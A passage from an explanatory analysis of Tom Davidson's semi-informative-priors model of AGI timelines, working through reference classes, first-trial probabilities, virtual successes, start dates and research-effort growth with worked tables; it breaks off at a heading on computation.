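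The calculation then depends on the total progress in human history, which he estimates is equivalent to between 80 and 260 years of progress at the 1957 pace. Two transformations in 80 such years is one in 40 per year, and two in 260 is one in 130. He finds similar rates for other recent years, such as 1977, because the pace has been fairly steady.

The report uses the strictest of these figures and puts the first-trial probability below 1/130. The summary relaxes this bound to 1/100. The loosest figure, 1/40, would not rule out any value Davidson takes seriously, since even his optimistic estimate is only 1/50.

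The number of past transformations matters just as much. If only the Industrial Revolution counts, the range is 1/80 to 1/260. If four developments count, it is 1/20 to 1/65. Someone who thinks AGI would change the world more than farming or industry did has no past cases to use, and Davidson accepts that this may be the right view. He finds the class somewhat informative because he believes a technology's impact has some bearing on how hard it is to develop. He gives it limited weight because there are so few examples.

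### Notable mathematical conjectures

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but Davidson trusts this class least. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long notable conjectures stay open, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

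Davidson calls mathematical conjectures the least informative of the four reference classes. AGI might resemble a conjecture if all it needs is one deep insight, such as a new algorithm, but he doubts that the two are much alike. A conjecture is a single precise question, and mathematicians can tell when somebody has answered it, whereas AGI has to do virtually every cognitive task at a competitive price.

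A first-trial probability of 1/170 gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and about 25% by 2100. This calculation lowers the yearly chance for each failure since 1956. But if the chance of solving a conjecture stays at 1/170 a year however long it has been open, past failures are no reason to lower the chance for AGI, and the forecast for 2036 would be 9%. The right forecast depends on whether old conjectures are harder to solve than new ones, which we can't determine from an average rate.

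### Settling on 1/300

Davidson looked at the constraints from the four classes together, since he didn't find a formula useful for combining them. He chose the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a preference for the higher end. If he had to pick one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify.

The table shows the chance of AGI these values imply within the first 50 and 100 years of effort, as judged in 1956, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

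| First-trial probability | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 20% | 33% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 9% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Counting calendar years, then, Davidson's best guess is about 4% by 2036, with a range of 1.5% to 9%. For 2100, his central figure is 18% and his range is 7% to 33%. He prints two significant figures so that readers can compare rows, but doesn't think the second one means anything. (Epoch AI's guide gives his best-guess first-trial probability as 4%. That is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would be 1/25, and would give a 15% chance by 2036.)

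The columns for 50 and 100 years are probably the best ones for a reader to question. The forecast for 2036 is 4.2% if a new field with an ambitious but feasible goal has a one in four chance of reaching it within a century, and 1.5% if the chance is closer to one in eleven.

Davidson's number looks fairly cautious given his own evidence. It is the estimate he labels conservative in the reference class he trusts most, and it is lower than the 1/170 from mathematics. The upper bounds of 1/100 and 1/130 allow a higher number, which may be why he adds "perhaps higher".

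The case against a much lower number is weaker. Of the four classes, only the technologies with a scientific field behind them give a lower bound, and that bound rests on Davidson's feeling that it would be unreasonable to be more pessimistic. The transformative developments and the technologies of 2020 give only upper bounds. The conjectures suggest a higher number, but he gives them the least weight. A sceptic who thinks AGI has little in common with antibiotics or the atom bomb could therefore choose 1/10,000 without contradicting much else in his evidence, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 0.2%.

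### Other reference classes

The report's reviewers proposed several other classes. Davidson lists them in a note but says he isn't sure what first-trial probabilities they would suggest.

One possible reference class is extremely hard ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. Only the last has been achieved. If people pursued all six for 2,000 years and succeeded at one, the first-trial probability would be about 1/10,000, far below Davidson's lower bound. He could fairly object that no serious research field was working on any of these for most of that time, so few of the years should count as trials. But then the question is again whether having a research field makes as much difference as he thinks.

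Another suggestion was to use the time between the first idea for a technology and its realisation. The examples were computers, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Babbage designed his general-purpose computing machine in the 1830s, and engineers built the first electronic one in 1945. If that wait of about 110 years were typical, it would suggest a first-trial probability near 1/110. Flight took over 2,000 years, which would suggest a probability below 1/2000. The two estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, a wider spread than Davidson's preferred range.

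Reviewers also mentioned hard business problems as a possible reference class, and two ways of replacing AGI with something easier to measure. A forecaster could extrapolate to when machines will have automated 90% of present-day jobs, or to when the world economy will pass a certain size. Both methods would require a trend and a threshold instead of a list of past projects.

Epoch AI considers the most important part of the framework to be the reference classes, together with the upward adjustments for research effort and computation. It also says the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. The reviewers' suggestions support this, since some could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

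### Vague wording and a changing target

Davidson admits that he defines his classes with vague words such as "ambitious", "serious" and "high impact", so two people could apply them to the same history and come up with different lists. A strict reading of "serious", for example, would exclude most early work on flight and so shorten the time flight seems to have taken.

Davidson raises a harder problem, which is that his method might give the same estimate for AGI as for an AI that plays chess like a grandmaster, or for a superintelligent one. He thinks the estimate would change somewhat, because the class of transformative developments would be the wrong one for a chess program, and the class of feasible technologies would fit superintelligence less well than AGI. But how much the estimate should change would again be a subjective judgement.

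Davidson doubts that small changes to the definition of AGI would change his judgements. His definition requires AGI to cost no more than a human worker. Without that condition, AGI would be easier to build and should arrive sooner, but none of his four arguments involves cost, so his estimate would probably stay at 1/300. It would probably also stay the same if he replaced "virtually any cognitive task" with "most cognitive tasks", because his method is too coarse to reflect the difference, even though two such milestones could be years or decades apart.

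### Testing the method on the predictions of 1920

Davidson proposed testing whether the method is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the technologies to which it gave a 20% chance actually arrived. Someone would list the things that people in 1920 expected to be a big deal in the twentieth century, apply the framework to each using the knowledge of the time, and compare the forecasts with what happened. He also suggested collecting predictions from between 1850 and 1920 that seemed highly ambitious or crazy when people made them, and counting how many came true. He left both tests to future research.

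Suppose the list for such a test contains 100 technologies, and serious work on each began in 1920. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, about 21 should have arrived by 2000, since 80/(299 + 80) is 21%. With 1/100 the number would be about 45, and with 1/1000 about 7. These numbers differ enough that even a rough count could rule out part of Davidson's range.

The hard part would be making the list. People remember predictions that came true better than ones that didn't, so a list drawn from memory or popular histories would repeat the selection bias in Davidson's eleven milestones. The researcher would have to work from documents of the period and include every technology that met a fixed standard. They would also have to decide, without using hindsight, which of these a serious field was working on in 1920.

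## How much the failure so far should lower the estimate

If nobody had tried to build AGI before 2021, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give a 5.1% chance of success by the end of 2036, because 16/(299 + 16) is 0.051. In Davidson's central calculation for calendar years, 64 years of failure lower that chance to 4.2%, a drop of less than one percentage point.

The size of this reduction depends on the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes (v), and the regime start date. The 4.2% figure assumes one virtual success and a start in 1956.

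### Confidence about how hard AGI is

Two people can both give AGI a 1/100 chance in the first year of research but have different views about the true yearly chance, *p*. One is fairly sure that *p* is close to 1/100. The other thinks *p* is probably tiny but might be as high as 1/10, and gets 1/100 by averaging. Years without AGI should barely change the first person's estimate but should lower the second person's a lot, because they are evidence against the high values of *p* that make up most of the second person's average. The framework represents this difference by giving the first person many more virtual successes than the second.

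Davidson calculates how 50 and 100 years of failure would change a starting chance of 1/100. Each entry below is the chance of success in the next year.

| Virtual successes | After 50 failures | After 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

In the update formula, n failures add n/v to the denominator, so each failure adds 1 when v is 1 and 10 when v is 0.1.

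The choice of v should also reflect the reference classes, a point Davidson credits to his reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. If AGI clearly belonged to one class, and everything in that class had been about equally hard to build, a forecaster could be confident about *p* and use a high v. A low v suits a technology that loosely resembles several classes whose members vary widely in difficulty. AGI is much closer to the second case, since the milestones on Davidson's list took from 15 to 148 years and his four classes suggest different values of *p*.

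### The case for 0.5 to 1

Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1, mostly because of how reasonable the updates in the table look to him.

Davidson finds the update with 0.1 virtual successes much too large. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, 50 years of failure would happen about 61% of the time, so they are poor grounds for cutting the estimate to 1/600. The cut would make sense for someone who knew in advance that AGI was either very easy or very hard, since the failures would rule out "very easy". Using 0.1 virtual successes roughly describes that belief. It puts about two-thirds of the starting weight on yearly chances below 1/1000 and about 6% on chances above 1/20, and that 6% accounts for most of the starting average of 1/100. Davidson thinks none of the evidence he allows supports such a divided view.

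With ten virtual successes, a century of failure lowers the estimated yearly chance of AGI only from 1/100 to 1/110, which Davidson finds much too small an update. If the yearly chance were 1/100, a century of failure would have only a 37% chance of happening, so it is mildly surprising and should lower the estimate further. Evidence from many closely similar projects that AGI is hard could justify so small a change, but no such projects exist. Of the numbers of virtual successes in the table, he prefers 1, then 0.5. He expects readers to differ somewhat but would be surprised if many wanted a value far outside the range from 0.5 to 2.

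A weaker argument, which Davidson doesn't find very persuasive, is that v should not be above 1. He thinks *p* is more likely to be below 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000. For very small *p*, the starting belief gives each value a weight roughly proportional to *p*^(v − 1). If v is greater than 1, that weight rises with *p*, which contradicts his view. As a possible tiebreaker, he adds that v = 1 makes it easy to convert the first-trial probability into a median wait.

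All of this rests on intuition, mainly about how far failure should move an estimate, so the argument is partly circular. Davidson chooses v so that decades of failure have a moderate effect, and then finds that they do. The calculation is still useful because it shows what a moderate effect on next year's chance implies for 2036. But it doesn't refute the view that 50 failures should cut the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600.

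### What v does to the forecast for 2036

With failures counted from 1956, Davidson gets these chances of AGI by 2036:

| First-trial probability | v = 0.1 | v = 0.25 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.93% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

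Reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the central forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. The change matters more if the first-trial probability is 1/100 and hardly at all if it is 1/1000, where the forecast falls only from 1.5% to 1.4%.

Setting v too low is a riskier mistake than setting it too high. As v grows, failure lowers the estimate less, and the yearly chance of AGI approaches the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 can rise no higher than about 15%, and ten virtual successes already bring it close to that limit. But as v approaches zero, so does the forecast, whatever the first-trial probability.

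The table probably exaggerates the difference between v = 0.5 and v = 1, because a forecaster who lowers v has a reason to raise the first-trial probability. Davidson sets the first-trial probability partly by asking how likely AGI should have looked within the first 50 or 100 years of research. For any given first-trial probability, a lower v makes success within a century less likely, since the estimate falls faster as failures accumulate. With one virtual success (v = 1), a forecaster who wants even odds of AGI within 100 years needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100, and the forecast for 2036 is 8.9%. With half a virtual success (v = 0.5), Davidson uses 1/50 and gets 8.0%, compared with 6.4% in the table. But 1/50 is a generous rounding, since it gives a 56% chance within the century. Even odds require about 1/68, which gives a forecast of 7.3%.

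The choice of virtual successes matters more over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same change raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%. Davidson has no strong intuitions about such remote possibilities and finds both figures broadly acceptable.

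### When to start counting

For most purposes, Davidson counts failures from 1956, when AI became a research field. This date fits his first-trial probability, which he derived largely from what serious scientific fields have achieved. Under his definition, a year without any AI research isn't a trial.

He considers four other dates:

- 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. More exactly, it is about the first year in which $1 billion would have bought machines that could do 10^15 operations per second, the median estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith of what it takes to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks.
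- 1945 is his date for the first digital computer.
- 1650 is roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols.
- 5000 BC is for those who argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and that AGI would complete the same project.

The case for a start date of 2000 is that earlier researchers may have failed only because their machines were too weak. If so, their failures don't show that AGI is hard for people with better machines. But the date depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, and Davidson's thought experiment excludes such estimates. Without one, the isolated forecaster would have no reason to pick 2000 over 1990 or 2010. Davidson gives late start dates much less weight when he defines trials as calendar years than when he defines them by computation.

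With one virtual success, Davidson's forecasts for 2036 are:

| Start date | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Moving the start date from 1956 to 1945 adds only 11 failures and changes the estimate little. A late start date matters most for someone who initially thought AGI would be fairly easy, because the failures it excludes would have lowered that person's estimate the most.

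The last row looks like a serious problem for anyone who thinks AGI by 2036 is a real possibility. After about 7,000 failures, the starting belief makes so little difference that an optimist who starts at 1/50 and a pessimist who starts at 1/1000 both end up near 0.2%.

### Why ancient years should count for less

Davidson rejects the figures for 5000 BC because they treat every year as an equally good opportunity to build AGI. A forecaster learns from a failure only to the extent that success was possible. Nobody was going to build AGI in 3000 BC, even if it might be easy for people with computers, so its absence then is almost no evidence about *p* today. Technology also improves much faster now than it did in ancient times by every measure Davidson knows of, even though people may already have made most of the easy discoveries.

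He therefore counts an ancient year as a fraction of a trial, and tries three ways of setting the fraction:

- World population. Twice as many people should make about twice as much technological progress.
- Economic growth, measured as the percentage increase in gross world product. This tracks technology more closely than population does, but figures for the ancient world are hard to come by.
- Technological progress in the most advanced countries, measured as the percentage increase in French GDP per person. France has usable data and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

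Davidson considers each measure more relevant but less certain than the one before it. He expects the French figures to understate ancient progress, because better technology at that time often increased the population rather than making people richer.

In each case he scales the weights so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then add up to 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by technological progress. On average, it takes between about 30 and 50 of those years to make one modern trial. Davidson's forecasts for 2036 become:

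| Weighting of earlier years | First-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (168 earlier trials) | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth (220) | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Technological progress (139) | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| No trials before 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

A very early start date now gives an estimate between 1% and 7%, instead of 0.2%. With half a virtual success, it gives 1% to 5%. Davidson takes this as a reason for anyone who finds early start dates plausible to avoid the top of his range, but not as a reason to go below the range.

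The three measures agree fairly well, but they all assume that general progress, or a stand-in for it, can measure the chance of building AGI. A better plough raised output without bringing anyone closer to AGI in the way that a better computer does. If progress in mathematics and computing is what matters, the years before 1900 should count for even less than Davidson allows, and the right forecast is closer to the row with no earlier trials. His weights therefore probably make the forecast too low.

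A reader's comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a copy of Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another reason to treat periods of history unequally. Most people interested in when AI will arrive live late in the period between the idea of AI and its creation, so one of them chosen at random should expect to be near the end. If their number grows exponentially, the median person lives one doubling before AI arrives. But this argument is about the forecaster's place in history rather than how much a failed year reveals. It would also have supported the same conclusion at any earlier time when interest was growing.

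Taking the late and early dates together, Davidson widens his range for calendar-year trials from 1.5–9% to 1–10% and keeps his central estimate at about 4%.

### An early start is the same as a lower first-trial probability

A forecaster who finds a 5000 BC start plausible can keep the 1956 start date and lower the first-trial probability instead. With one virtual success, starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and counting 139 failures before 1956 gives the same belief about *p* in 1956 as starting that year with a first-trial probability of 1/(100 + 139), or 1/239.

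For other values of v, the earlier failures add n/v. With half a virtual success, the same 139 failures turn 1/100 into 1/378. (The general formula in Davidson's footnote multiplies the failures by v instead of dividing them, which contradicts his update rule. His own example isn't affected, because v is 1.)

With Davidson's other two weightings, a first-trial probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC falls to 1/268 or 1/320 by 1956. So a forecaster who starts at the optimistic end of Davidson's range and takes all of history into account ends up close to the central estimate of 1/300. This also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If a forecaster chose a low first-trial probability because humanity had gone thousands of years without building a thinking machine, moving the start date back to include those years would count them again.

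### What the failures show

Based on these calculations, Davidson thinks that researchers' long failure to build AGI can bring a forecast for 2036 down to a little under 5%. Anyone who goes much lower must, in his view, be relying on other reasons. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence for a low forecast.

The failures so far lower the estimate most for people who expected AGI to come quickly. With one virtual success, a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/10, they reduce the chance of AGI in the next 16 years from 64% to 18%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance falls from 14% to 8.9%, and with 1/1000 it falls only from 1.6% to 1.5%.

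Davidson notes that failure also puts a cap on the forecast, which is 20% with these inputs. No first-trial probability, however high, gives more. The cap for other inputs follows from the update rule. For a forecaster with almost no initial doubt, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is about v/n. Multiplying together the chances that each of the next m trials fails then gives approximately

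(n / (n + m))^v

Sevilla and Erdil's rule has the same form, with the number of past events in place of v. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the highest forecast that the failures allow. For the 16 years to 2036, the caps are:

| Failures counted from | v = 1 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 44% | 25% | 5.7% |
| 1956 | 20% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 5000 BC, with ancient years weighted | 5.3% to 7.3% | 2.7% to 3.7% | 0.5% to 0.8% |
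| 5000 BC, with all years equal | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The lesson holds comfortably for anyone who counts from 1956 and sets v, the number of virtual successes, between 0.5 and 1. The failures then rule out a forecast of 50% but allow one of 10%. The lesson is less secure for someone who sets v to 0.5 and uses the weighted count from 5000 BC. That combination caps the forecast at about 3% or 4%, so Davidson's 5% is a little too high as a limit on what failure can show, but it doesn't bring the forecast down to 1%.

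Someone can avoid this conclusion by treating all years equally, but this requires believing that a year in the Bronze Age was as good an opportunity to build AGI as 2019. Choosing a very low v is more reasonable. A person might think that intelligence depends either on a simple principle, which a few decades of research would probably uncover, or on so many separate mechanisms that the work will take millennia. For that person, 64 years without success are strong evidence that it will take millennia, and the failures alone could produce a forecast of 2%. Davidson's only answer is that the evidence he allows doesn't support such a sharp division.

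How much the failure so far should restrain optimists depends mainly on the start date. An optimist who counts only from 2000 can still give AGI a chance of more than 40% by 2036. Optimists therefore have a motive to argue that early AI research was never a real attempt, and pessimists have a motive to start counting in the ancient world.

How much the past failures should lower the estimate also depends on the length of the forecast. Sixteen years is a quarter of the 64 years from 1956 to 2020, which leaves a good deal of room for success. For a single year, the 64 failures cap the chance at about 1.5%, so they justify great doubt about AGI arriving in the next twelve months. The failures also count more against the 16-year forecast when trials are defined by amounts of research or computation, because those definitions imply a higher chance that AGI would already have arrived by 2020.

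The choice of v also affects the rule of thumb that a run of failures will probably last about as long again. That holds for one virtual success and no initial doubt. With half a virtual success, even odds come only after a further wait three times as long as the run so far. (Davidson says twice as long, which is the inverse of the chance for the next year and not the median wait.)

With one virtual success and a 1956 start, a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 requires a first-trial probability of about 1/241, and a 1% chance requires about 1/1521. So someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 would have to accept that in 1956, before any failed attempts, it was more likely than not to take over 1,500 years.

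## Counting research effort instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1957, when perhaps ten people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when about 22,400 researchers published papers on it. More people can try more ideas, so years with more researchers should probably count for more. Davidson's isolated forecaster knows how many researchers there were in each year and could take that into account.

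Weighting each year by its number of researchers would make 2019 count more than two thousand times as much as 1957. Davidson thinks this gives later years too much weight, because extra research usually brings diminishing returns. He defines a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years to date. The next trial therefore takes 10 more researcher-years when a field has accumulated 1,000, and 1,000 more when it has accumulated 100,000.

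If the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage each year, the total research effort to date eventually grows at the same rate, and each year then contains the same number of trials. So 1957 and 2019 may still get equal weight. But the forecast now depends on how fast the field grows, because faster growth puts more trials into each year.

### Jones's model of research

Davidson justifies the 1% trial with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology (here, AI technology) and L the number of researchers. The speed of progress is

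dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further research. If φ is positive, earlier progress makes researchers more productive, perhaps by giving them better tools. If it is negative, earlier progress makes them less productive, perhaps because they have already found the easy ideas.

The argument requires φ to be below 1. If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double technology's percentage growth rate. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, including Jones, found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

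Now let R be the total researcher-years to date. Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A^φ gives

A^(−φ) × dA/dt = δ × L

Adding up both sides over time turns L into R:

A^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) = δ × R

Solving for A gives

A = k × R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

and k is another constant. A 1% rise in R therefore multiplies A by 1.01^m, however much research people have already done. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2 and technology advances by 2.01%, which is two successive advances of 1%. If every 1% advance in technology has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI, every 1% rise in cumulative research must have a constant chance too.

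That last condition is harder to defend than the limit on φ. Davidson chooses percentage advances because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the progress AGI requires. He also thinks successive 1% advances involve similar amounts of qualitative progress, since impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each advance. This would be difficult to check because there is no agreed unit for the level of AI technology.

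### The definitions Davidson rejects

Davidson also tried counting each researcher-year as a trial, and counting percentage increases in the number of researchers within each calendar year. The table compares these definitions with the one he prefers, assuming a field that grows by 11% a year. The last column gives rough figures that assume one virtual success and enough failures that the starting belief hardly matters.

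| Trial | Trials per year as the field grows | Chance of AGI next year after 1,000 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | Rise exponentially | 10% |
| 1% more researchers within a calendar year | Rise in a straight line | 0.2% |
| 1% rise in total researcher-years | Stay constant | 0.1% |

The 10% arises because a field growing at 11% a year always does about a tenth of its research in the latest year. If every researcher-year counts equally, next year always looks like a large new opportunity, even after a million years of failure. Seen from 1956, this definition also concentrates the probability of AGI in a period of about 20 years. It might make AGI much more likely after 50 years than after 30 or 70, which is strangely precise for someone with little idea how hard AGI is. This definition would follow from Jones's model if φ were exactly 1, but Davidson knows of no evidence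 for that.

Counting percentage increases within each year gives more plausible forecasts. It allows for diminishing returns when many people work at once, but not for the research that earlier generations have already done. Davidson rejects it mainly because it has no simple connection to Jones's model.

People tend to join a field that is making progress, so rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is some evidence that AGI is getting closer. Under all three definitions, the trial count includes the extra work these people do, but leaves out the evidence that earlier work was making progress.

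### Carrying over the first-trial probability

Davidson converts the 1/300 he chose for calendar years into a first-trial probability for research effort, though ideally this probability would come from data on how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took. He chose 1/300 for a serious research field without specifying how fast the field grows. For the conversion, he picks a typical growth rate and sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as before. If AI research grows faster, the forecast rises.

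For typical growth he uses 4.3% a year, the growth rate Bloom and his co-authors found for the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. For AI he uses 11%, based on the 2019 AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. In its data, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in 20 years, or 11.4% a year.

Growth of 4.3% produces about 4.2 rises of 1% each year, and growth of 11% produces about 10.5. So a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The easiest way to do the calculation is to keep 1/300 and measure AI research in typical years. The 64 years of failure then become about 159 trials, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become about 40:

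40 / (299 + 159 + 40) = 40/498 ≈ 8.0%

(Counting the 1% rises directly gives the same answer, with a first-trial probability of about 1/1,266.)

The forecast nearly doubles, from 4.2% to 8%, although there are two and a half times as many trials per year. The 24 extra future trials alone would raise it to about 10%, but the field's growth also implies 95 more past failures, which lower it to 8%.

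Davidson assumes that total research was already growing steadily when the count began in 1956, because starting from zero would make the first researcher-year an infinite percentage increase. At 11% growth, this implies that the research done before 1956 equalled nearly ten years of work by everyone in the field that year, which seems generous for a field that was just starting. Even if the true amount was a tenth of that, the forecast would fall only to about 7%.

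### How much the growth rates matter

With a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gets these chances of AGI by 2036:

| Growth of AI research | Typical growth 4.3% | Typical growth 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 11% | 7.6% |

(The figures in the last column come from an appendix table that he mistakenly labels 4.3%.)

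Even very fast growth in research effort has a limited effect on the forecast if it has been steady since 1956. The 16 years to 2036 contain a fifth of all the trials from 1956 to 2036 whatever the growth rate, so with one virtual success the forecast can't exceed 20%. A recent acceleration also has a limited effect, because growth in total effort takes time to catch up with growth in the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until 2020 and 16% a year afterwards, the forecast is about 9.7%, the same as for 16% throughout.

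The available sources suggest that AI research has grown by between 3% and 21% a year, but none directly measures average growth in the number of researchers. Attendance at the largest conferences rose by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. OECD figures show AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year over the last ten years of that period. Davidson also estimates growth from headcounts, assuming there were ten researchers in 1956. The 22,400 researchers who published in 2019 then imply 13% annual growth, while an estimate by the Chinese company Tencent of 200,000 researchers in 2017 implies 17%. The two headcounts differ by a factor of nine, but over six decades this changes the annual growth rate by only four percentage points.

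The typical rate is just as uncertain, and there are good reasons to think 4.3% is too low. Davidson notes that large, slow-growing fields have the most influence on a national average, so a typical field may grow faster. His alternative of 8.6% is at the high end of the rates for the individual fields that Bloom and his co-authors studied. Ideally, the rate would come from the same projects that Davidson used to choose 1/300. Effort on at least one of them, the atom bomb, must have grown far faster than 4.3% a year.

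Another problem is that he compares growth in AI papers with growth in American researchers. In the AI Index data he cites, AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers tripled over the same 20 years, so papers in general grew by about 5.4% a year. Using that as the typical rate would lower the forecast to about 7%.

Davidson's range is 2% to 15%. The low end combines a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/1000 with 7% growth, and the high end combines 1/100 with 16% growth. His other inputs matter more here than for calendar years because there are more failures to learn from. Using half a virtual success lowers the central figure to 5.8% and the high end to 8.8%, while starting the count in 2000 raises them to 10% and 25%. He takes both possibilities somewhat seriously and treats their effects as cancelling out.

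### What has happened to growth since

More recent counts suggest slower growth than 11%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Growth averaged 8.8% a year over that period and was 6.3% in the final year. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) uses a different database and reports growth from just under 10,000 publications in 2000 to 60,000 in 2024, or about 8% a year.

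If the growth rate is 8.8% for the whole period, the central forecast falls from 8% to 7%. If, in addition, typical growth is 8.6%, the forecast is 4.3%, almost the same as when counting calendar years. According to Stanford HAI, AI papers already made up 40.9% of computer science publications in 2024, so they can't keep growing faster than the rest of the field for long.

But papers have become a worse measure of the research most likely to lead to AGI. Stanford HAI found that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, but only 11.5% of the AI papers with a known affiliation in 2024. Leading companies also increasingly withhold details of how they train their models. A paper count could therefore miss much of the growth in their research staff.

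Other papers have little to do with building AGI. AI-related publications in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, according to the United Nations University, but this mostly reflects scientists using AI in their own subjects. Headcounts are also hard to compare. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States alone in 2025, about ten times the worldwide figure for 2019 that Davidson cites. Most of that difference must come from different definitions of a researcher. The newer data are therefore some reason to lower the growth rate to 8% or 9%, but they don't establish how fast the relevant workforce has grown.

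### AI systems as researchers

All of these figures are numbers of people, which can't grow at such rates forever. Davidson calculates that 22,000 researchers growing by 12.9% a year would become 360 million by 2100, about 5% of today's world population. He expects the number to level off by then, after which trials would become steadily rarer. If growth continued at 12.9% until 2100 and then stopped, the chance of AGI taking more than 10,000 years, as judged in 1956, would be 32%. It is 3% when each trial is a calendar year.

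In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI systems will add to the effective number of researchers, which they were already doing by 2026. Alphabet reported that AI generated half of the new code at Google, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Writing code is only part of AI research, so these reports don't measure AI's share of the research as a whole.

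Suppose the number of human researchers keeps growing at 11%, and from the end of 2026 AI systems add enough work to account for a quarter of all research. The forecast for 2036 then rises from 8.0% to 8.8%. It rises to about 10% if AI systems do half of all research, and to about 16% if they do nine-tenths. These increases are modest because a trial is a percentage rise in all the research ever done. Permanently doubling research effort can eventually double that total, but this adds only about 16 trials, each equivalent to a typical year.

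Rapid growth in AI labour would matter much more than a large but constant share. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If AI systems matched human researchers at the end of 2026 and their contribution then grew at that rate for ten years, the forecast would be about 34%. This is probably too high, because it assumes that each additional chip adds as much research as the last and that experiments don't need the same chips.

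Jones's model also behaves differently once technology can be used to create more researchers. If L rises in proportion to A, the speed of progress is proportional to A^(1+φ), and percentage growth accelerates whenever φ is above zero. A 1% rise in cumulative research can still serve as a trial, but the trials arrive faster and faster. Davidson has since worked on this possibility, often called an intelligence explosion. His profile at Forethought, the research organisation he later joined, lists a September 2026 article on the subject. The claim in its title is that data bottlenecks will slow such an explosion but won't prevent it.

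Counting AI systems as researchers also breaks the rules of the thought experiment. The isolated forecaster is allowed to know how many researchers there are, but deciding whether to count an AI system as one requires evidence about what it can do, which the framework excludes. The count also becomes partly circular as AI systems do more of the research, because a system that could fully replace AI researchers would already have many of the abilities that define AGI.

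## Counting computation instead of years

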